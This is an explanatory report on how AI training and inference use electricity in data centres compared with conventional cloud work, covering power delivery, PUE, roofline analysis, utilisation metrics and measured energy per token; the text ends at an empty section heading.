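# Electricity and Water Use of AI Training and Inference, Compared with Conventional Cloud Computing

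## How data centres use electricity

Artificial intelligence (AI) uses electricity and water mainly in data centres, which are buildings that house servers, storage systems and network equipment, along with the machinery that powers and cools them. A developer first trains an AI model, setting its internal numbers, called weights, in one long computation. The developer then serves the model, running it to respond to users' requests. Training and serving share the grid, and often the building, with older data-centre work such as hosting websites, databases and company software, but these kinds of work draw power in different ways.

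### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts (W). A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is the total electricity used over a period, measured in watt-hours (Wh), which take the same prefixes. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW for a day uses 100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 MWh, or 2.4 GWh.

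A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW and a very large AI centre can draw more than 100 MW, according to *Artificial intelligence*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A site drawing 100 MW uses 2.4 GWh in a day, while one drawing 20 MW takes five days to use the same amount. The larger site needs that energy five times as fast, so it needs wires, transformers and generators with five times the capacity.

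Daily energy use can also be converted back into average power. If N people each use E watt-hours a day, their average power is N × E ÷ 24 hours. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks, applies this formula to relate personal use to the grid: a billion people using 24 Wh a day each would average 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A data centre's load factor is its average power divided by its peak power over a period. A site that peaks at 100 MW would use 2.4 GWh in a day if it ran at that peak throughout, so if it uses 1.8 GWh, its load factor is 75%. Electropedia's entry on *load factor* (1973), part of the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, also allows dividing by some "other specified demand", and warns against using the term without stating the demand and the period. Dividing by the capacity of a 150 MW grid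 connection instead gives the same site a load factor of 50% for that day.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a data centre at the point of interconnection, where the utility's network ends and the site's own begins. Sites above 100 MW should connect to the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Transformers then lower the voltage in steps. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for an association of grid engineers, describes a Google data centre where the first transformer lowers the voltage to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts and another lowers it to around 400 volts.

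At most sites the power next passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The most common design has two converters and a bank of batteries. The first converter turns the grid's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC), and the second turns it back. The batteries connect to the DC link between the converters, so they can take over as soon as the grid voltage drops. At the largest sites the batteries last only a minute or two, which is long enough for backup generators to start.

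Distribution units divide the power from the UPS among racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. In a conventional rack, power supply units convert the AC to DC at 48 volts, and regulators on the circuit boards lower the voltage again, as Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*. The processors run at 0.8 to 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power fluctuations in AI training.

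Engineers lower the voltage in many steps because current equals power divided by voltage, and the heat a wire gives off rises with the square of the current. High voltage moves power with little loss, but chips need about one volt, so the last reduction happens next to the chip. At 48 volts, a 100 kW rack needs more than 2,000 amperes and a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000, so the largest operators are moving to 800 volts DC or similar inside the rack.

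Every stage of power delivery turns some electricity into heat. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution network, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators beside the chips. After these losses, 77–85% of the electricity reaches the chips, which turn almost all of it into heat. Fans or liquid coolant carry the heat away, and cooling equipment releases it outdoors, in some designs by evaporating water. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at efficient sites in the largest class and over 30% at less efficient company-owned sites, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

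### IT load and overhead

The IT load is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw, without the building's cooling and power conversion. Operators relate it to everything else through power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its IT equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.25 has an IT load of 80 MW and an overhead of 20 MW, so the overhead is 25% of the IT load but 20% of the total. Meier and colleagues cite an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's sites and about 1.56 for the industry. With 100 MW from the grid, a site could run about 92 MW of IT equipment at Google's average and 64 MW at the industry's.

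PUE is less exact than its two decimals suggest. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), the international standard for PUE, requires operators to add up energy over twelve months but lets them meter the IT share at the output of the UPS, at the output of the distribution units or at the IT equipment itself. Metering at the UPS counts the wiring losses after it as IT energy, which lowers the PUE without saving any energy. Fans inside a rack count as IT equipment, while chillers count as overhead. Server power supplies and the regulators on server boards also count as IT equipment, so a data centre with a low PUE can still have large conversion losses. By Mughees and colleagues' figures, those two stages lose 12–17% of the energy that enters them.

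The ISO/IEC standard forbids using PUE to compare data centres, because weather, spare capacity and how heavily the servers are used all affect it. PUE also does not reflect how much work the servers do with their energy or how much water the site needs. A separate ratio, water usage effectiveness (WUE), measures the litres of water a site consumes per kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

### Training, inference and conventional cloud

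An ordinary server runs on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose processors. AI work runs mostly on accelerators, which are chips for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator server combines several of these chips with fast links to other servers and a host, the CPUs and memory that supply the chips with data. According to *EasyRider*, a rack of CPU servers peaks at around 30 kW, while a modern accelerator rack draws more than 100 kW. Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kW for Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72.

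A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the maker's rating for the sustained power it can draw. Analysts without meter readings often estimate energy use by multiplying TDP by the number of chips and the hours, so a thousand chips with a TDP of 1,000 watts come to 24 MWh a day. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) lists TDP among the coarse measures that still dominate the understanding of AI's energy use. The estimate leaves out the host server and the building, and it assumes that the chips always run at their rating. A CPU's power falls when it has no work, but a GPU with a program loaded can keep drawing well above its resting power.

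A training run is the single long computation, spread over many accelerators, that sets a model's weights. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to train the largest version of its Llama 3 language model. Each accelerator processes part of a batch of training examples. The accelerators then exchange results, adjust the weights and start on the next batch. Because they have to wait for one another, thousands of chips slow down and speed up together. Mughees and colleagues describe facility power that drops from near its full level towards an idle floor of 20–25% within seconds and climbs back as quickly. Engineers call this a power swing.

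The same run looks steady over hours because it keeps its accelerators at or near rated power for days or months. Mughees and colleagues therefore compare training with a large industrial load, while Meier and colleagues class it as highly variable. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different timescales. The load is flat for a utility planning next year's supply, but a generator near the site is exposed to the swings. Training also tolerates interruption. The software periodically saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, so a power failure erases only the work done since the last save. Many training centres therefore have no UPS for their servers.

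Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. In the second, decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. Bahi counts 100 to 500 input tokens and 250 to 500 output tokens as a short chat answer, so even a brief reply takes hundreds of decode passes. Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip. Work is compute-bound when it is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, and memory-bound when it is limited by how fast the chip can fetch data.

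Operators also batch requests during inference. Larger batches make better use of the accelerators but keep each user waiting longer. Demand varies by time of day and day of the week, with sudden bursts, and operators can rarely delay requests until the grid has spare power. To answer quickly at busy times, they keep spare machines running, which use electricity even while idle.

Conventional cloud workloads include web serving, databases, storage and business software, most of it run on CPUs. A conventional data centre runs many unrelated tasks that start and stop at different times, so the rises and falls in their power use largely cancel out. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a steady base load with little fluctuation. Customers' contracts require near-constant availability, which makes the UPS indispensable and leaves little room to reduce power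 use on request.

Few sites run only one of these loads. Traditional data centres also contain GPUs, and Song and colleagues expect individual AI sites to increasingly combine training and inference. Even at an AI-focused data centre, where accelerators are the main equipment, the utility's meter records one total for the whole site.

### Kinds of evidence and why they disagree

Researchers use several methods to separate the loads. They use the design of chips and models to predict which tasks should draw the most power, and they measure the power drawn by known models on known hardware. They estimate the power and energy of past training runs from the number of chips, their ratings and the length of the run. Operating facilities supply recordings of power during training, production records of inference and logs from whole server clusters. Grid incidents and trials show how entire sites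 respond when the voltage drops or a utility asks for less demand. Companies and researchers also track cooling and water use. National and global estimates are based on server shipments, facility data and growth scenarios.

Results from these methods often conflict, mostly because they use different measurement boundaries. The measurement boundary is the list of what an energy or water figure includes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes the active accelerators, their host, the idle machines on standby and the building's overhead. It leaves out model training, networks outside the data centre and users' own devices. Bahi adds the manufacture of the hardware as a fifth possible component. In Google's measurements, the active accelerators account for only 58% of the energy of a typical text request, so a study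 of the chips alone would miss the other 42%. Only one of the 134 estimates in Bahi's database counts idle capacity in full.

The measurement boundary does not explain every gap between estimates. Elsworth and colleagues cite two sets of benchmark measurements that differ sixfold for the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. One benchmark they review handles requests one at a time, while another groups them into realistic batches, which spreads the chip's power over more answers. Requests also vary in size, since a two-line reply and a long chain of reasoning can each count as one request.

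Company data could settle many of these differences, but companies publish little of it. Bahi collects 134 estimates, of which 98 come from models of the computation and 22 from direct measurement. A single modelling study supplies 91 of the 134. Elsworth and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive published an average electricity use for a ChatGPT request in June 2025 without explaining what it covered. According to Meier and colleagues, data centres and their suppliers also often keep the exact specifications of IT equipment confidential, and grid operators struggle to predict the voltage at which a site will disconnect.

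## Theory: why AI work is limited by arithmetic, and when it is not

Operators publish little about how they run their accelerators, but chip makers publish how fast each chip can calculate and fetch data. An engineer can use these two speeds to predict which tasks will keep a chip's arithmetic units busy and therefore draw close to its rated power.

### The roofline model

An accelerator does its arithmetic on the chip itself but keeps most of its data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the chip. A calculation therefore takes at least as long as its arithmetic and at least as long as its data transfers. Accelerators can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. The roofline model expresses this as a limit on speed:

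attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the maximum speed rises in a straight line and then turns flat. Tasks under the slope are memory-bound, and tasks under the flat part are compute-bound. The two parts meet at the break-even intensity, which equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth.

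Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 lists a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second figure applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern. Most language models have no such pattern, so engineers halve the figure to about 989 trillion. The break-even intensity is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte.

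Multiplying two square matrices, each 4,096 numbers wide, takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, at two bytes per number, so it moves 6 × 4,096² bytes, or about 101 million. The intensity is 4,096 ÷ 3, or about 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times the break-even. At the H100's published speeds, the arithmetic would take 0.14 milliseconds and the transfers 0.03, so the task is compute-bound.

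In a language model, the two matrices usually have very different shapes. The weight matrix may be thousands of numbers wide in both directions, while the other has one row for each token in the batch. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, shows that the weights then make up nearly all the data, and that with 16-bit numbers the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens. An H100 is therefore compute-bound when it processes about 295 or more tokens each time it reads the weights.

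Real chips do not follow the roofline exactly. According to the same chapter, H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their published peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper GPUs, reports that a single large matrix multiplication reached about three quarters of the peak on Nvidia's L40S and slightly exceeded the peak on two consumer cards. The break-even also differs from chip to chip, so the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of inference, takes this into account. The break-even has tended to rise because chip makers have improved arithmetic faster than memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

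### Training, prefill and decode

Training easily passes the 295-token threshold. In one of the textbook's examples, 128 GPUs share a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each GPU processes about 16,000 tokens every time it reads the weights. Prefill usually passes the threshold too, because prompts often run to hundreds or thousands of tokens and operators can group shorter ones.

During decode, each pass through the weights produces only one token per request. With 16-bit weights, the chip fetches two bytes for each weight and performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. The weights of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 take up 16 GB. An H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read them from memory and about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A single user could receive at most about 210 tokens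 per second, and the arithmetic units would be busy 0.3% of the time.

Requests served together share each reading of the weights from memory, so a batch of a hundred takes almost no longer than a single request. Arithmetic becomes the limit for this part of the model only when roughly 300 requests share a batch.

Larger batches do not raise the intensity of attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the software stores results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache and reads the cache again for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch adds data as fast as it adds arithmetic. The chapter *All About Transformer Inference* in *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that attention during prefill has an intensity of about half the prompt length, so it is compute-bound on an H100 for prompts longer than about 590 tokens.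 During decode, the intensity stays near 1 at any batch size.

The same chapter calculates the effect for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. The weights take up 26 GB and the cache for one 8,192-token conversation takes up 6.7 GB, so the caches for four conversations take up more memory than the weights. One request could produce about 200 tokens per second, 16 requests about 790 in total and 240 requests about 960, although the chips' memory would be full at around 16 requests. If the cache were five times smaller, the total for 240 requests would rise to about 4,500 tokens per second. Later models, including Llama 3, have smaller caches partly for this reason.

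*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory with hardware counters on an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a break-even of roughly 150 operations per byte. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, performed about 95 operations per byte in prefill and about 8 in decode. The prefill figure is also below the break-even, perhaps because chat prompts are often short, but the chip's delays had different causes in the two phases. In prefill, the main matrix operations mostly waited for the arithmetic pipelines or for earlier calculations to finish. In decode, waiting for memory was the main cause of delays, and full pipelines caused only 3–4% of them.

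Training and prefill are therefore mostly limited by arithmetic, while decode often is not, although large batches can bring part of it close to that limit. Ma and Patterson note that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so they can choose a separate batch size for each.

### Why web serving and databases wait

A web server or database does little arithmetic for each byte it handles. To find a customer's record, a database follows an index from one place in memory to another, comparing a few values at each step, and then copies out the record. The processor cannot fetch everything in advance because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

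The delay of each fetch therefore matters more than bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, ordinary memory takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds to respond, and flash storage takes tens of thousands. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through up to 300 clock cycles during one memory read and at least 30,000 during one flash read. If the record is on another server, the request and the reply also have to cross the network.

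Decode and index lookups both wait for memory. In decode, the software reads the weights in a predetermined order, so it can keep the memory transferring data at full speed. An index lookup uses only a small part of the bandwidth while the processor waits. During longer waits for storage or the network, the processor switches to another request or idles. An ordinary server's power use therefore rises and falls with the number of requests, and such servers rarely run at full load for long.

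Some conventional work, such as video encoding and scientific simulation, can also keep arithmetic units busy for hours, while an accelerator that serves a chatbot may be mostly idle at quiet times of day.

### Power draw and the achieved arithmetic rate

A chip draws static power whenever it is on and dynamic power when its circuits are active. Compute-bound work keeps the matrix units active almost constantly, which pushes the chip towards its power limit. The H100's limit is up to 700 watts, and operators can set it lower. Power stays near the limit as long as data keeps arriving, so a training run can look like a steady load for weeks.

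The arithmetic rate that a chip achieves can be far below its peak during the same period. Engineers usually report it as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), where FLOPs are floating-point operations:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations the model needs per token) ÷ peak arithmetic rate

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% in steady operation for a training run on Nvidia B300 GPUs. Each GPU did about 470 trillion useful operations per second out of a possible 2,250 trillion. Including the slow periods after restarts, the average was 18%. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training jobs on a group of large internal clusters at Nvidia averaged about 20% over two weeks. They consider 35–50% healthy.

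GPU power falls proportionally less than MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 small training jobs on six types of GPU. MFU was below 1.3% with one sequence per batch and 28–44% with 128, yet the GPUs drew about 60% as much power with one sequence as with 128. On the A100, each additional percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts. They used one GPU at a time, so their results leave out the delays that occur when thousands of chips exchange data.

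Several things separate the achieved rate from the peak without lowering power to the same extent. One is the chip's clock. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the published peak assumes the highest clock speed, but the chip keeps adjusting its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. They estimate the achieved rate as:

utilisation = share of cycles in which the matrix units are active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

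If the matrix units are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. The chip may still be at its power limit, because it slows its clock to stay within that limit.

MFU also leaves out work that uses electricity. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, and the Beam figures exclude these repeated operations. Chips also process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any gaps with zeros. This padding added an average of 2–3% to the arithmetic in Pedersen and colleagues' tests on large, well-aligned matrices.

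Time spent waiting for other accelerators also lowers MFU. The roofline model applies to the network if network bandwidth replaces memory bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model calculates that when two TPUs split a matrix multiplication, the work is compute-bound only if the dimension they split is longer than about 8,750 elements. A chip's power does fall during a long wait, which contributes to the power swings that accompany training steps.

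Published MFU figures can also be wrong. The training software for one 288-GPU job at Nvidia reported an MFU of 54%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient on the company's clusters. The software had counted operations that the model did not perform, and hardware counters showed about 26%. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use for estimating a site's power unless it comes with a power measurement on the same type of chip.

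### The energy of moving data

Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a widely used comparison by the computer engineer Mark Horowitz. Reading 64 bits from ordinary memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. These figures are for older chips, with circuits of around 45 nanometres.

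HBM uses less energy per bit than ordinary memory because it sits next to the processor. Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 12 watts for an ordinary memory module that transfers 51 GB per second and 40 watts for a stack of the newest HBM that transfers 1,638 GB per second. Dividing power by bandwidth gives about 1,900 picojoules per 64 bits for the ordinary module, which is within Horowitz's range, and about 195 for HBM. Reading a 16-bit weight from HBM therefore takes about 49 picojoules.

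An H100 doing 989 trillion operations per second at 700 watts would use about 0.7 picojoules per operation, including the energy for everything else the chip does. When decode serves a single request, fetching each weight takes about 49 picojoules, and the two operations that use it take about 1.4 in total. When 295 requests share the weight, one fetch supports 590 operations, which take about 420 picojoules, so fetching falls to roughly a tenth of the total. These estimates combine published ratings from different chip generations, but they show how larger batches save energy.

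They also help explain why a memory-bound chip does not drop to its idle power. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks on Nvidia's newest GPU generation, Rubin. At 40 watts each, the stacks would draw 320 watts before the chip did any arithmetic. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of models that process images and text on small GPUs, found that average power was the same whatever the input, even though decode is memory-bound and took about ten times as long per token as prefill. The memory and the links to it stayed highly active throughout.

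Larger GPUs do not always behave this way. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured inference on Nvidia's H100 and B200 in *Where Do the Joules Go?* and found that power rose with batch size, since a larger batch uses more of the chip's circuits. At small batch sizes the GPU spends much of its time waiting and draws static power for longer, which raises the energy per token. The power a serving site draws therefore depends on the batch sizes its operator chooses, which depend in turn on how fast users expect answers.

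### Lower precision and mixture-of-experts models

Developers can store weights in 8 bits instead of 16. If they keep 16-bit arithmetic, the intensity doubles because each weight takes one byte instead of two, and an H100's break-even falls from about 295 requests to about 150. If the arithmetic also uses 8 bits, the chip's peak rate doubles too and the break-even returns to about 295. Below the break-even, decode is still faster than with 16-bit weights because the chip reads half as many bytes of weights.

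Converting between number formats takes extra work, which can outweigh the savings from low precision when batches are small. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of models used more energy than 16-bit versions at batch sizes of 8 to 16, but less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons at batch sizes of 65 to 256. Low precision makes utilisation figures harder to compare. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of 4-bit training, measures speed against the chip's 16-bit peak, so its MFU can exceed 100%.

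A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many separate networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for each token, according to Patel and Singh. This cuts arithmetic per token by almost three quarters compared with using every weight. All the experts must still be in memory, because the model might send a token to any of them.

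The mixture-of-experts design also makes decode harder to batch. One of the Qwen 3 models that Wang and colleagues tested has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. If tokens spread evenly, each expert receives a sixteenth of the batch, so an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous requests, instead of 295, for the experts to become compute-bound. The experts are usually spread over several chips, which adds network traffic. Mixture-of-experts models can still save energy because they do less work overall. In Chung and colleagues' measurements, one used less than a third as much energy per token as a conventional model with a similar number of weights.

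### Compute-bound chips and the supply of chips

People also call AI progress "compute-bound" to mean that developers want more accelerators than they can buy or power. This is independent of the technical meaning, because a company can be short of accelerators while each one it owns spends most of its time waiting for memory. Chips with faster arithmetic but the same memory would then do little to help it serve more users.

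Memory can be the scarce part. Patel and Singh cite an analysis by the IEA, which found that a shortage of HBM began in 2025 and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Such a shortage limits how many accelerators can be finished, however much arithmetic their processors could do.

Electricity can limit output in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should judge inference by the energy each token takes, extends the roofline idea from a chip to a whole site:

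tokens per second = the lesser of (arithmetic rate ÷ operations per token) and (IT power ÷ energy per token) × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of this capacity that the site turns into output, after allowing for uneven demand and spare machines. Suppose a site has 80 MW for its IT equipment and runs a model that needs 2 joules per token. It can produce at most 40 million tokens per second, and adding accelerators would raise that limit only if they used less energy per token.

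Whether power or computing capacity is the limit also depends on which arithmetic rate the analyst uses. *Position* gives the example of a model with about 65 billion weights running on an H100. Power appears to be the limit if the analyst uses the chip's theoretical peak rate, but computing capacity is the limit at the rate the chip achieves in service, which includes time spent waiting for memory.

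## Bench measurements of servers and models

In a bench test, researchers run a known model on hardware they control, change one setting at a time and record the power draw. They can measure it at several points. A sensor on each GPU measures the power used by the chip and its memory, counters in the CPU track the CPU's power, a controller on the server's main board reports the total for the machine, and the distribution unit in the rack measures what the machine draws from its socket.

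### The power of a training server

Few public measurements of a recent accelerator server existed when Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested one at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. The server held eight H100 GPUs, and its maker rated it at 10.2 kW. They measured power at the rack's distribution units, so the figures include the CPUs, memory and fans. They trained ResNet, an older type of image classifier, with two batch sizes, and fine-tuned (trained further) a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights to answer questions about pictures. They also ran stress tests that kept the processors as busy as possible, which gave an upper bound on power use.

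| Work | Median power (kW) | Share of rating | Average GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% | – |
| ResNet, 512 images per batch | 4.68 | 46% | 36% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 | 61% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 7.92 | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 | 78% | 100% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 | 83% | 100% |

The server's power draw stayed well below its 10.2 kW rating, probably because the rating allows for every component running at its maximum. Eight GPUs at 700 watts each account for 5.6 kW of the rating, which leaves 4.6 kW for everything else. The server drew about 8.4 kW in the combined stress test, so if the GPUs were at their limit, the other components drew only about 2.8 kW.

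A training run that draws less power can use more energy if it takes longer. In the two ResNet runs, the larger batch raised median power by about 1.6 kW but cut training time from almost 27 hours to just over 5, so energy use fell from 123 kWh to 30 kWh.

Measurements of a single server don't capture the effects of many servers waiting for one another. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, therefore combined the Brookhaven data with published power records from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for runs on up to 64 similar servers. A 64-server run of a model with 175 billion weights averaged 7.67 kW per server, close to the 7.79 kW average for Llama 2 on one server. The Llama 2 average was the highest of any run, at 76% of the server's rated power. A much shorter fine-tuning job on 64 servers averaged only 5.91 kW per server, although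 individual readings reached 8.76 kW. The job lasted under two minutes, so starting and stopping probably took up much of that time.

Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts a server's power from the arithmetic it does in each training step. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for estimates that assume servers draw their rated power. The records came from benchmark runs that lasted about a day at most, and the longest 64-server run took less than an hour.

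On newer chips, the gap between rated and actual power depends heavily on the model. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested Nvidia's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts. The chips reached 93% and 92% of their ratings when training ViT-Large, an image model that consists mostly of a few large matrix multiplications, but only 58% and 46% when training a ResNet. ResNet splits its work into many small operations, and the GPU appears to idle between them. The B300 also trained the ResNet at about a third of the B200's speed, so its lower power draw did not save energy. The team read the sensor of one GPU in eight and kept the training images in GPU memory, which removed any delay from loading data.

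Averages also don't show how much power varies during a job. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, took ten readings a second on servers with four H100s each. Each GPU drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test. While 16 of the servers trained an image generator, their combined power varied between about 12 and 48 kW, compared with roughly 7 kW at idle and 56 kW at the rated maximum. These readings cover the CPUs and GPUs but not fans, memory or network equipment.

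Operators can also set a chip's power limit below its rating on purpose. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), Meta's engineers describe how they planned a 150 MW site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, each with a limit of up to 1,200 watts. When a site's supply is fixed, a lower limit makes each chip slower but leaves room for more chips:

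total speed = (power for IT equipment ÷ power per GPU, including its share of other equipment) × speed per GPU

The team projected that total speed would be highest with each chip limited to 960 watts, 80% of its maximum. Matrix arithmetic slows by a smaller percentage than the power is cut, and network communication time barely depends on the chip's power. Memory bandwidth stayed the same between 1,200 and 1,000 watts but fell by 15% at 800 watts. The team chose the limit using simulations, before the chips were in use. Multiplying 83,000 chips by 1,200 watts would overstate the GPUs' planned power by a quarter.

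### Energy per token and per response

Researchers usually report inference energy in joules (J) per output token. A joule is one watt for one second, so 3,600 J equal 1 Wh. The result depends on when the measurement starts and stops, because batches are only partly full at the beginning and end of a test.

Chung and colleagues used the method of the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, which avoids this problem by measuring a steady state. They loaded each model into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Once the batch was full, they measured the GPU energy used while it stayed full and divided it by the number of tokens produced in that time. They tested 46 models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations.

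The task affected energy use more than most other choices did. With each model at its most efficient setting on B200 chips, an ordinary conversational reply averaged 717 tokens and 184 J, or 0.05 Wh. A graduate-level science problem, which the model reasoned through at length before answering, averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 J, or about 1.3 Wh.

Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a direct comparison of the two modes. On one B200, a conversational reply without reasoning used 95 J and a science problem with reasoning used 2,192 J, 23 times as much. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token used 0.312 J instead of 0.151 J. Longer answers need larger KV caches, so only 128 fit in a batch, compared with 512 conversational replies. Even with 128 requests in both batches, a reasoning token used 1.5 times as much energy.

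Adding an image to the prompt multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, partly because the GPU sat idle while the CPU prepared the image. Generating one short video took 26,000 J to 1.16 million J, or about 7 to 320 Wh, depending on the model, the resolution and the number of frames. At equal delay, the newer B200 chip used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35%.

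ML.ENERGY's figures cover only the GPUs. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also measures the CPUs, the memory and the whole server, and labels every reading as prefill or decode. On servers with four H100s each, energy per token rose 7.3-fold between the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Energy therefore grew more slowly than the number of weights, which rose 70-fold, although Niu and colleagues describe it as growing faster.

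Energy use on the same hardware varied widely with the software. vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM used 25–40% less energy per token than Transformers, a general-purpose library, but about three times as much during prefill. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 8 bits instead of 16 saved about 30% of the energy. Software can also distort comparisons between chips. Zand and colleagues found that one of two servers with identical B300 chips took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce its first token, because it ran a development version of vLLM.

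### A fixed cost and a cost per step

A figure in joules per token suggests that each token costs the same, but part of the energy goes into work that the GPU does once per request, however long the answer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, separate the two parts. For a batch of B requests that each produce N output tokens:

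energy of the batch = E_fixed + N × E_step

E_fixed covers prefill and the set-up of the computation. E_step is the energy of one decode step, which adds one token to every request in the batch. Dividing by B gives joules per request, and dividing by B × N gives joules per output token:

joules per token = E_fixed ÷ (B × N) + E_step ÷ B

They measured GPU energy on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, 16 requests in a batch and prompts of 2,048 tokens, the fitted E_fixed is 277 J, or 17.3 J per request. Each step takes 5.6 J, or 0.351 J per request. The formula then gives:

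| Output tokens per request | Joules per request | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.3 + 3.5 = 20.8 | 2.08 |
| 128 | 17.3 + 44.9 = 62.2 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 17.3 + 179.7 = 197.0 | 0.38 |

The 512-token answer uses the least energy per token because it spreads the 17.3 J over more tokens, but it still uses more than nine times as much electricity as the 10-token answer. A company that reports falling joules per token may therefore be using more energy per request if its answers are getting longer.

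The formula came within about 5% of the measurements for this set-up, but it was 39% too high for a single request with a 512-token prompt and 10 output tokens. It also fails for very long answers, because the KV cache grows with every token and each step reads more data. With 16 requests and 512-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.55 J per token for answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 J per token for answers of 8,192 tokens. Most of these tests used a basic implementation of attention. A more efficient one, FlashAttention-2, cut the energy per token by 13–52% in a comparison on the H100, so the rise may be smaller on a production system.

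### Batch size and delay

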